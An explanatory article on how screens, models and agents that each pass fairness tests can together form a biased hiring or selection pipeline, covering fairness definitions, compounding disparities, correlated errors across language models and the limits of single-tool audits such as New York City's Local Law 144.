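# How agents that test as fair on their own can form a biased pipeline

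## What a pipeline of agents is and how its bias is measured

Organisations increasingly split a decision about a person among several pieces of software. In hiring, for example, one program finds applicants, another scores them, and a third writes the summary that a recruiter reads. Each program is a component, meaning a model, an agent or a simple rule that someone can run and test on its own. Together they form a pipeline, a system in which the output of one component determines what a later component receives. Auditors commonly check such systems for bias one component at a time. Every component can pass while the pipeline still favours men over women, or the young over the old.

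The problem predates language-model agents. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied systems built from classifiers that are "fair in isolation", meaning that each satisfies some definition of fairness when it runs alone. They found that such classifiers can form an unfair system, and that classifiers that look unfair alone can form a fair one. Testing each part separately therefore can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair.

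### Agents and the ways to connect them

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is such a model inside a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (a web search or a database query, say), and the result returns to the model as new text. A multi-agent system has two or more agents with at least one link between them. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a file that both can edit.

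Vendors use the word "agent" more loosely. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, uses "workflow" for a fixed sequence of modules that summarise, score and decide, even when a language model does each step, because no module chooses its next action based on what it finds. The distinction matters little for studying bias, because a fixed rule that discards half the applicants affects the rest of the pipeline as much as an agent that discards them.

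LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is a documented example of a pipeline of agents. According to VentureBeat's *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents*, the company's chief AI officer, Deepak Agarwal, told a conference in June 2025 that the product was live. A supervisor agent takes the recruiter's description of the role and passes it to a sourcing agent, which searches for candidates and gives the recruiter a list with written reasons why each might fit. ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) lists further sub-agents for evaluation, outreach and screening, and reports a pool of more than 1.2 billion profiles.

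The simplest pipeline is a row of filters: applicants → screen A → remaining applicants → screen B → shortlist. Screen B never receives the people screen A removed. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a partly automated version from end to end at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, the analyst shortlists some of them, and the employer chooses from the shortlist. Nobody records which profiles the platform left out, so the analyst cannot tell whether one group is missing from the results.

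Other systems multiply scores. A job site might use one model to estimate the chance that a user clicks on an advertisement and another to estimate the chance that the employer replies, then rank advertisements by the product. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 give a product of 0.20. If either model's score is near zero, the advertisement ranks low, whatever the other model's score.

Text can also pass down a line of models, from résumé to summary to assessment to decision. Each model reads only what the previous one wrote, so later models can't recover anything the first summary omits. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, built a related system in which messages go both ways. A candidate-side agent holds the résumé, an employer-side agent holds the job posting, and neither can see the other's document. The employer's agent learns about the applicant only through messages,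 and fixed rules turn the two agents' changing scores into a pass or a fail.

In a discussion, each model's answer becomes part of every other model's next input, so no model is upstream or downstream of the others. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, gave several models the same question about a person's income or credit risk, showed each model all the others' answers, and let them revise until they agreed or reached the maximum number of rounds.

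Some of these arrangements are more common than others outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and as of mid-2026 found few organisations deliberately connecting agents. Where firms did combine several agents for outside customers, a router typically passed a query to a specialist along with the full original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Messages are unlikely to be garbled in such hand-offs, but filtering can still affect the results because its effects don't depend on misunderstanding.

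The main appeal of these pipelines is that they save time. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a multi-agent assistant that builds a profile of each applicant, verifies it against public data and scores it. A human makes the final choice. On 64 real applicants for a programming job, the system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. However, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many of those who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which humans play no meaningful part.

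The Barcelona audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall, the outcomes of men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but in the middle salary bands women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the reference group's rate. No one aged 55 or over appeared in the pipeline, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The data did not include skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the gaps came from discrimination or from differences in qualification, or how much the software and the analysts each contributed.

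### Three definitions of fairness

Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, A for the group a person belongs to (0 or 1), and Y = 1 for a person who really is qualified. Demographic parity is the condition that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and a screen advances 40 men and 20 women. Both rates are 20%, and parity holds. (*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) calls it a stronger version of the US "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must reach at least 80% of the highest group's.)

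Now add that 40 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and that everyone the screen advanced was among them. Every qualified man got through, and half the qualified women did not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to parity on this ground and on another: a perfect screen, one that advances exactly the qualified, would accept 20% of these men and 40% of these women and so would fail. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which compares only the qualified:

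Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

A screen that advances 20 of the 40 qualified men and 20 of the 40 qualified women, and nobody else, satisfies equal opportunity because it advances 50% of the qualified people in each group. The same screen breaks demographic parity, since it accepts 10% of all men and 20% of all women. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity requires a trustworthy record of who was qualified, and in hiring that record is often missing.

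The choice of fairness definition matters even in a pipeline of two steps. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the first screen advances 40 men, all qualified, and 20 women, of whom only five are qualified. This satisfies demographic parity, because the screen advances 20% of each group. The second screen is perfect, so it passes all 40 men and the five qualified women, which satisfies equal opportunity among the people it receives. Each screen meets a recognised standard, but the pipeline as a whole passes 20% of the men who applied and only 5% of the women.

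Individual fairness concerns pairs of people, and groups do not enter into it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, required that similar people face similar probabilities of each outcome:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here Mx is the set of outcome probabilities that the classifier M gives to person x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition becomes |p_x − p_y| ≤ d(x, y), where p_x is person x's chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other must have between 50% and 70%. A screen that gives the second applicant 45% is unfair to that person even if its totals for men and women match.

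The weak point of this definition is d, the measure of how alike two applicants are, because somebody has to supply it. Dwork and colleagues called access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They also proved that any later step that uses only the classifier's output preserves individual fairness. The proof doesn't cover most pipelines, because a second screen uses the résumé again or selects from the remaining applicants.

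Auditors report how far a system falls short of a group condition as either a difference or a ratio. Madigan and colleagues take the absolute difference between men and women in measures such as accuracy or the share of truly positive cases that a model identifies. Galdón-Clavell divides one group's selection rate by another's. The same gap can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. For example, acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5 because one group is accepted half as often as the other.

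### Two things that studies call bias

The literature uses "bias" for both group disparities and leans. A group disparity is a difference between demographic groups in an outcome or an error rate. A lean is a systematic preference for one option, and it need not involve a demographic group. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), an agent with no assigned ethical framework negotiated as if it favoured the prioritarian one, which gives extra weight to the worst off. The paper calls this lean an intrinsic bias. Madigan and colleagues make the same distinction about earlier work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which a population of models came to favour a particular choice. They treat this as a real collective effect, but one that Ashery and colleagues did not study as a question of fairness.

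A lean turns into a disparity when the preferred option is more common in one group. Zhao and Wei warn of a feedback loop in which screening models prefer text that other models wrote. Suppose such a screen advances 50% of model-written résumés and 30% of the rest, and that 60% of younger applicants but only 30% of older ones use a writing model. Younger applicants then advance at 42% and older ones at 36%, even though the screen doesn't use age. An experiment that finds a lean has found a possible cause of unfairness, but it usually lacks the facts about applicants needed to tell whether anyone is worse off.

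### What it means for a component to be reasonable

"Individually reasonable" means that a component passed an isolated test, in which a tester ran it alone on inputs they chose and the measured gap stayed within a stated threshold. The result can change if the inputs or the threshold change.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of this sort for automated hiring tools, but it does not require an assessment of the wider process around the tool. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. Only 5% of the covered employers had published an audit, and employers with bad ratios have a reason not to publish, so the 96% probably overstates the share of tools that would pass.

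Even when each filter genuinely passes a fairness test, the small disparities the test allows can compound. Suppose three filters in a row each accept women at 0.9 times the rate of men among the people who reach that filter. Each filter clears a threshold of 0.8, but the ratio for all three together is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the threshold.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

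Researchers often call the bias of an assembled system "emergent", but they use the word for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that testing each agent alone did not show the bias. Reid and colleagues use the word this way when they describe behaviours "that no single agent exhibits in isolation". The bias of the three filters above is emergent in this sense, although anyone who had the three ratios could have predicted it by multiplying them.

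A stronger claim is that no one could have predicted the result from the components' average scores. Averages omit joint behaviour, meaning how the components' decisions coincide on the same cases. Gao and Jiang compared their two-agent procedure with a single call to the same model, GPT-5.5, running each three times on 191 borderline applications. They set the single call's pass mark so that each procedure issued 150 passes in 573 decisions. The single call passed 43 applications every time and the two agents passed 36 every time, but only 24 applications were in both groups. If an employer had used the two procedures as successive filters, those 24 would have been the ones that reliably passed both, and that number cannot be calculated from the pass rates. The study made no demographic comparison, so it shows that equal pass rates can hide differences in who advances, but it does not show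 which groups those differences would harm.

The strongest claim would be that even a complete description of each component, covering its response to every possible input, could not predict what the system does. For a pipeline whose wiring is known, this is false. Let x be an applicant and z whatever the first component passes on. Then

Pr(advance | x) = Σ_z Pr(z | x) × Pr(advance | z, x)

The first factor describes the first component, the second factor describes the second, and the wiring determines how to combine them. If a summariser labels a given résumé "strong" 60% of the time and "mixed" otherwise, and the next model advances 70% of the "strong" and 20% of the "mixed", the applicant's chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Averaging these chances over the people in each group gives the group rates. Where a component ranks a whole batch, x stands for the batch. A discussion only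 adds terms, since each round's answers are part of the next round's input. The calculation assumes that the descriptions include any memory the agents keep, and that there are no unnoticed links between the agents.

The evidence from Madigan and colleagues supports the middle claim, although they state the strongest-sounding one, that nobody can predict what a group of agents will do by looking at what its members do. They compared each model's bias when it answered alone with the bias of the group. The solo test did not measure how a model responds to other models' arguments, which a discussion depends on.

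An employer or a bank cannot test a component that reads free text on every possible input, and buyers often know far less about a component than they could. For example, neither the Barcelona agency nor its auditor had access to TalentClue's matching rules or to any internal fairness tests. One response is to have each supplier state what its component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold, which software engineers call a contract. Without something like this, a buyer usually has only a few average scores from tests of each component on its own, and these do not show which people each component accepts.

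## Hiring screens that each treat two groups alike

Even small disparities compound over a series of screens. Suppose an employer uses five screens, and each one passes 50% of the men who reach it and 47.5% of the women, so women pass at 95% of the men's rate. An auditor who tested any one screen would find a gap that hardly seems worth reporting. But if 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, about 313 men and 242 women pass all five, so the women's overall pass rate is about 77% of the men's (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

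That is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The four-fifths rule began as a US federal guideline for identifying selection rates to investigate, so a ratio under 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination by itself. Four of these screens would give 0.81, which is above the threshold. If the ratio at each screen were 0.99, it would take 23 screens to fall below 0.8.

Small gaps are also hard to detect at a single screen. Distinguishing 47.5% from 50% takes roughly 6,300 people in each group for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, so an audit with a thousand men and a thousand women would usually find no significant gap at any given screen.

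The gaps build up like this only if they favour the same group. A screen that favours women by some factor cancels one that favours men by the same factor. Each ratio also has to describe the people who reach that screen. If an auditor tests every screen on the full set of applicants, the ratios may have little to do with who gets the job.

### Who passes both screens

Suppose a hiring pipeline has two screens and 400 applicants, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. Screen 1 passes 100 people from each group. When an auditor runs screen 2 on all 400 applicants, it also passes 100 from each group. Both screens satisfy demographic parity exactly, so there is no small gap that could compound from one screen to the next.

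Now suppose that in group A the same 100 people pass both screens, while in group B passing one screen is independent of passing the other. Then only 50 members of group B pass both, so the employer hires 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Pass Screen 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Pass Screen 2 when it runs on all applicants | 100 | 100 |
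| Pass both | 100 | 50 |
| Pass rate at Screen 2 among those who passed Screen 1 | 100% | 50% |

The gap appears in the bottom row, where an auditor runs Screen 2 only on the people Screen 1 passed and finds a ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths line. This test needs different inputs but no new statistical method. In practice, though, whoever sells or audits Screen 2 may have no access to Screen 1.

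Write X = 1 for passing Screen 1 and Y = 1 for passing Screen 2. Within either group,

Pr(X = 1 and Y = 1) = Pr(X = 1) × Pr(Y = 1) + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far the two decisions go together. Separate tests give the two pass rates and so the product, which is 0.25 for both groups. They don't give the covariance, which is 0.25 in group A and zero in group B. When two screens each pass half of a group, the share that passes both can be anything from 0% to 50%.

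The covariance can differ between groups for ordinary reasons. Suppose members of group A have résumés in a familiar format, so that half of them would pass any screen of this kind and the other half would fail every one. Members of group B have foreign degrees that the screens score haphazardly, which gives each person a 50% chance every time. Tested on its own, each screen passes 50% of both groups. But half of group A would pass both screens, compared with only a quarter of group B, because anyone in group A who passes the first screen also passes the second, while a person in group B still has only a 50% chance.

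### Parity at every stage

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, proved that if every screen satisfies demographic parity among the people who reach it, the final selection satisfies parity among everyone who applied. They call the first property local fairness and the second global fairness. In their model, candidates go through k stages, each of which reveals more about the candidates still in the running, as an interview does after a résumé.

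The proof uses the chain rule of probability. Let Sᵢ = 1 if a candidate passes stage i, and let A be the candidate's group. Nobody passes a stage without having passed the one before, so

Pr(Sₖ = 1 | A) = Pr(S₁ = 1 | A) × Pr(S₂ = 1 | S₁ = 1, A) × … × Pr(Sₖ = 1 | Sₖ₋₁ = 1, A)

Local fairness means that each factor on the right has the same value for both groups. The products are then equal too, which is global fairness. This result does not apply to the two screens in the table because the factor for Screen 2 is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

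The same argument works for equal opportunity if every probability is also conditioned on the candidate being good, and "good" means the same thing at every stage. The converse is false for both definitions, because a selection can end in parity if a later stage makes up for an unequal early one.

Requiring parity at every stage can make the final selection worse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group are good candidates. The employer can interview 120 people and must hire 80. Résumés show exactly which men are good but give no information about which women are. Interviews show whether any candidate, man or woman, is good.

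If the employer needs parity only at the end, it can interview 40 good men and 80 randomly chosen women. About 40 of those women are good, so it can hire 40 men and 40 women, all of them good. If it needs parity at each stage, it must interview 60 men and 60 women. Only about 30 of these women are good, so about 10 of the 40 women it has to hire are not. Precision, the share of hires who are good, falls from 100% to 87.5%.

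Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision possible under global fairness divided by the best possible under local fairness. In this example the price is 1/0.875, or about 1.14. They prove that it cannot exceed either 1/α, where α is the share of candidates in the final selection, or 1/q, where q is the share of candidates who are good.

To measure the price in practice, they took three standard datasets (on income, reoffending and credit), reduced each to six yes-or-no features, and artificially split the features between two stages. For a final selection of 30% of the candidates, the price reached a ratio of 1.6 in some cases, which would mean, for instance, a precision of 80% under global fairness and 50% under local fairness.

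Requiring parity at every stage generally reduced the quality of hires less when the first stage revealed each candidate's group. But in those cases the best globally fair selection tended to be more unequal at the first stage. Across the experiments, the gap between the groups' first-stage pass rates reached 0.6. When group membership was revealed only later, the globally fair selection stayed closer to parity throughout. An employer who wants both good hires and rough parity at each stage can therefore either hide group membership at the first stage or impose parity there, though in a few cases neither worked well.

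These figures assume a selector who knows exactly how every feature relates to quality, and a pool so large that one candidate's chances don't depend on who else applied. A real employer has neither that knowledge nor such a pool, so I expect the direction of these results to carry over better than the figures themselves.

### Stages that look for different things

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that fair stages can make an unfair pipeline. This result and the chain-rule proof for equal opportunity are both correct, though they seem to conflict. The proof assumes that every stage uses the same definition of "good", but in real hiring the definitions often differ. The people who choose whom to interview look for a résumé that deserves an interview, while the people who hire look for someone who can do the job.

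Suppose 100 men and 100 women could do the job well. Of these, 90 men and 60 women have résumés that deserve an interview, perhaps because fewer of the women got advice on writing a résumé. The first stage interviews everyone whose résumé deserves it, regardless of gender. The second stage hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity perfectly by its own standard, but the pipeline hires 90% of the capable men and 60% of the capable women, so the women's rate is 0.67 times the men's.

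Bower and colleagues also worked out when the fairness of two stages does multiply. Let I = 1 if a person gets an interview, H = 1 if the person gets the job, and Y = 1 if the person can do the job. Group 0 is the majority and group 1 the minority. They assume that

(1 + ε) × Pr(I = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) ≤ Pr(I = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

(1 + δ) × Pr(H = 1 | I = 1, Y = 1, A = 0) ≤ Pr(H = 1 | I = 1, Y = 1, A = 1)

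and that nobody gets the job without an interview. Then capable members of the minority get the job at no less than (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate. The demanding assumption is the one about interviews. It compares people who can do the job (Y = 1), although the interview stage may never have tried to measure that. The assumption is plausible when one organisation runs both stages with the same goal, and much less so when an employer buys the first screen from a vendor.

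When the factors do multiply, a correction has the same effect on the expected result at any stage. In one of their examples, 90 majority and 10 minority candidates apply, equal shares of each group are qualified, and the company interviews 20 people and hires two. With equal rates throughout, the expected hires are 1.8 from the majority and 0.2 from the minority. Tripling the minority's relative chance at the interview stage gives 15 majority and 5 minority interviews, and expected hires of 1.5 and 0.5. Tripling it at the hiring stage instead leaves the interviews at 18 and 2 but gives the same expected hires. But a late correction is limited in any actual round of hiring, because if only one minority candidate gets an interview, the company can hire at most one.

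### Needing every yes, or only one

A candidate must pass every screen in a series, which logicians call an AND. Dwork and Ilvento also studied the OR, where one acceptance is enough, as when a student applies to several colleges or a buyer asks several banks for a loan. They mostly used individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances.

The paper's example of an AND is going to university, which takes both admission and money. Ten students have identical academic records, and the university admits them all. Two have family funding or a scholarship, and the rest need help with some or all of the tuition. The financial aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, say 50%. The two with funding can attend without aid, but a student with no other means has a 50% chance of attending. Each office treated the ten students alike, yet their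 chances of attending ended up very different. Somebody has to decide which similarities between students matter for the whole process, because neither office's own measure of similarity determines that.

For an OR, a person whose chances at n colleges are p₁ to pₙ has an overall chance of

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

if the colleges decide independently. Suppose one student has a 50% chance at each of two colleges and another has a 1% chance at each. Their chances of at least one offer are 75% and about 2%. The gap has grown from 49 percentage points to about 73, so two colleges that each respect a limit of 49 points together exceed it. With many more colleges the gap shrinks again, since even the weaker student will eventually get an offer. Dwork and Ilvento proved that adding another fair classifier is safe when everyone already has at least a 50% chance of one yes and the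 new classifier also gives everyone at least 50%. They point out a simpler source of unfairness too: two equally good students have different chances if one can afford more application fees.

Groups with equal average chances can also end up with different success rates. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a yes on each application, while in the other group half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75% on a single application. After two applications, 93.75% of the uniform group and 87.5% of the mixed group have at least one yes. If people needed a yes on both, the mixed group would do better, with 62.5% succeeding compared with 56.25% of the uniform group.

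The reversal holds whenever two groups have equal pass rates at each screen. The share of people who get at least one yes equals the sum of the two pass rates minus the share who pass both, so any advantage a group has under AND becomes an equal disadvantage under OR. In the table above, 50% of group A and 25% of group B pass when one employer uses the screens in a row. If two employers each use one of the screens, 50% of group A and 75% of group B get at least one yes.

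### Rejection by every employer

Job seekers usually apply to several employers, so the outcome that matters most to them may be whether every employer rejects them. Researchers call this universal rejection "systemic exclusion". It becomes more likely when employers use the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Buying a more accurate model may therefore not provide an independent judgment.

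They then simulated a labour market in which 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, the share of applicants with no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a random mix of the language models, the share was around 20%. It rose somewhat when the firms were restricted to one company's models, or to the latest model from each company. It rose much more when every firm used the same model, because they all interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

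Some of that exclusion may be justified, because some résumés are a poor fit. Exclusion from interviews also differs from exclusion from work. Kim and colleagues ran another version in which 30 firms each hired one person from 60 applicants, so 30 people found jobs whatever models the firms used. Those who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highest had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. None of these simulations compared demographic groups.

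Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made that comparison in *Monocultural Biases*. They tested ten openly available models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral. They ran two versions of each model. The base version has had only the initial training on large amounts of text, and the post-trained version has had further training to make it a useful assistant.

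Each of the 760 prompts, ten for each of 76 occupations, described a vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to interview. For each prompt, the researchers made eight variants of one applicant by changing the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year, to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. Skills, degree and work history stayed the same. Every model judged every variant 20 times, ten with that applicant listed first and ten with the applicant listed second. The callback rate is the share of those 20 trials in which the model chose the applicant.

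Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave them a callback rate below 50%. By that measure, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model independently had an even chance of giving an applicant a rate below 50%, about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications. Measures of the match between the vacancy and applicants' job titles, degrees and skills explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for base models and 16.5% for post-trained ones. The models became better at picking the stronger applicant, which an employer would want from any single model, and so they increasingly rejected the same weaker applicants.

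Qualifications can't explain the differences between demographic groups, because the same qualifications appeared in every group. Base models excluded 2.9% of applicants in the least affected of the eight groups and 8.3% in the most affected. For post-trained models, the figures were 12.2% and 21.7%. Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. Post-trained models excluded an average of 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants after post-training, and the shift lowered their callback rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Shifts by race and gender were less consistent and depended heavily on a few models.

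Whether post-training made the groups more unequal depends on the measure. The difference in exclusion rates between the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between those rates fell from about 2.9 to about 1.8 because exclusion rose so much for all groups.

Most of these models would probably have passed separate audits. In nine of the ten post-trained models, the callback gap between older and younger applicants was ten percentage points or less. With callback rates around one half, a ten-point gap is about 55% against 45%, a ratio of 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The harm came from nearly all the models being biased in the same direction when screening the same applicants.

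The 17.3% figure depends on the study's setup, so it doesn't estimate how many real job seekers every employer would reject. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, exclusion ranged across groups from 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. The rise after post-training and the disadvantage for older applicants appeared with both prompts, so those findings are more reliable than any particular exclusion rate. The study also used short structured profiles and gave every model the same instructions, which real employers wouldn't do.

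### What New York City audits

The yearly audit under Local Law 144 covers one tool at a time. An independent auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that uses five tools in a row could publish a ratio of 0.95 for each and would not have to publish the combined ratio of 0.77.

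An audit's result can depend heavily on the data used. The city's rules allow historical data from the employer's own use of the tool. If the tool runs second, that data covers only people who passed the first screen, which is the right population for finding the gap in the table. But the rules also allow pooled data from several employers, whose earlier screens may differ, and test data when there isn't enough history.

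For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of résumés from real job advertisements, so that they knew whether the two applicants were equally qualified and, if not, which was better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant in 96% of the unequal pairs. When the applicants were equal, some models favoured one demographic group in certain occupations, including Black and women candidates for software engineering jobs. This is a careful test of one screen on applicants that the researchers designed. To test a second screen, an auditor would have to send the résumés through the first and use only those that passed.

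The law was still the city's main rule on hiring tools in September 2026, when the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in the United States. Enforcement may become stricter, because the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has gained funding and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Stricter enforcement would mean more audits, but each would still cover one tool.

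Auditors don't have to check for age bias, although age was the main source of unequal exclusion among the ten models. Requiring this check would help only partly, because an employer can't see whom other employers reject. Bone and colleagues propose that central regulators run standardised audits across firms to measure how far the firms' biases coincide.

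## A fair team selection followed by a fair promotion

When a manager promotes one member of a team, each person's chance depends on who else is on the team. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes cohort pipelines, in which one stage selects a group of people, the cohort, and the next stage scores each member in a way that can depend on the rest of the group. The paper's main example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the best performer.

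They work with individual fairness, so d(u, v) again measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C be the team the company hires. Hiring is fair if, for any two candidates u and v,

|Pr(u ∈ C) − Pr(v ∈ C)| ≤ d(u, v)

Let f(C, u) be the score that person u gets in team C, which in this example is the chance of promotion. Scoring is fair within a cohort if, for any two members u and v of the same team,

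|f(C, u) − f(C, v)| ≤ d(u, v)

A manager who always promotes the best performer breaks this second condition, because two nearly equal colleagues could have chances of 100% and 0%. To satisfy it, the manager has to hold a lottery that favours better performers, in which any two colleagues' chances differ no more than their performance does.

Neither condition compares people on different teams. Suppose four equally good candidates form a red team and a blue team, and the company tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. The manager then promotes everyone if the red team was hired and nobody if the blue team was. Each candidate has a 50% chance of a job, and teammates always get the same score, so both conditions hold exactly. But a red-team hire is certain of promotion and a blue-team hire has no chance, which is the largest difference possible. This can happen with any division into teams,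 so the company can put its favourites on the red team.

If two independent screens judge each person separately and both respect d(u, v), u's chance of passing both differs from v's by at most 2d(u, v), a limit that doesn't hold for cohort pipelines.

The unfairness can also come from an ordinary promotion rule. In an example from a talk by Dwork and colleagues, a company hires a team of two from four people, here named Priya (quality 0.8), Sam and Lee (both 0.5), and Tom (0.2). The difference between two people is the gap in their quality. The better member of the team has a 60% chance of promotion, and the other has a 40% chance.

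| Team | Chance of being the team hired | Chances of promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priya and Sam | 50% | Priya 60%, Sam 40% |
| Priya and Lee | 30% | Priya 60%, Lee 40% |
| Tom and Lee | 20% | Lee 60%, Tom 40% |

Both conditions hold here too. Sam and Lee are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of a job. But Sam only works with Priya, so Sam's overall chance of promotion is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Lee sometimes works with Tom, so Lee's chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 24%.

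### Teams built with good intentions

A company might pair every minority hire with a stronger colleague who can act as a mentor. Suppose a minority hire and a majority hire both have a quality of 0.5. The minority hire works with someone at 0.9 and the majority hire with someone at 0.1. If the chances of promotion in each pair differ by the gap in quality, the minority hire has a 30% chance of promotion and the majority hire has a 70% chance. A company that wanted to hold minority staff back could build the same teams, and Dwork and colleagues point out that an outsider would struggle to tell which motive the company had.

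Another well-meant practice is to put talented minority hires on the same team for mutual support, while spreading talented majority hires across the other teams. Dwork and colleagues calculated the chances of promotion in two teams of five, with one promotion available in each. On the stronger team, two people with a quality of 0.8 each had a 35% chance. On the weaker team, the only person at 0.8 had a 57% chance. Someone at 0.6 on the weaker team had a better chance (36%) than someone at 0.7 on the stronger one (25%).

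The company could instead separate its talented minority hires so that each one stands out. That helps them get promoted, but it backfires if the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average quality. With the same two teams, everyone on the stronger team would get 60 and everyone on the weaker team 40. Whether a way of forming teams is fair therefore depends on a pay policy that the company may not have chosen yet.

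### Why separate audits find nothing

An audit of the hiring stage compares candidates' chances of getting a job, and an audit of the promotion stage compares teammates. Neither compares Sam's chance of promotion with Lee's, because the two never work on the same team. With two hiring screens in a row, an auditor could find the gap by running the second screen on the people who passed the first. Here, running the promotion stage on the people who were hired isn't enough if the auditor checks each team separately. The auditor has to compare similar people across teams, and a company that hires only one team has no second team to compare.

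Checking averages doesn't solve the problem. A company could give minority and majority hires teams of the same average quality and still put a slightly better majority colleague on every minority member's team.

Dwork and colleagues also proved that a malicious company can easily pass the hiring audit. The company starts with a list of teams it would accept. It can give these teams probabilities that make hiring fair if two conditions hold. Some of the teams must together contain every candidate exactly once, and for any candidates u and v, the share of teams containing u must differ from the share containing v by no more than d(u, v). These conditions restrict how often each person appears but not who appears with whom, so the list could consist almost entirely of teams whose most talented member is from the majority. A college could use the same method to admit classes with a good mix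 of interests, so using it isn't evidence of bad faith.

### All applicants or only those hired

Someone who does compare people across teams still has to decide whether to count applicants who never got a job. Suppose Alice and Bob are similar candidates, with d = 0.1. Each has a 10% chance of a job, and they never appear on the same team. If a rejection counts as a score of zero, the fairness condition for the whole pipeline is

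0.1 × |f(Alice) − f(Bob)| ≤ 0.1

This holds even if Alice is certain of promotion once hired and Bob has no chance. Dwork and colleagues imagine a company whose offer letters state the new employee's chance of promotion. Alice's letter would say 100% and Bob's 0%, although the pipeline counts as fair across all applicants. If the fairness test counted only the cases in which each of them is hired, the factor of 0.1 would drop out, and their chances of promotion could differ by at most ten percentage points.

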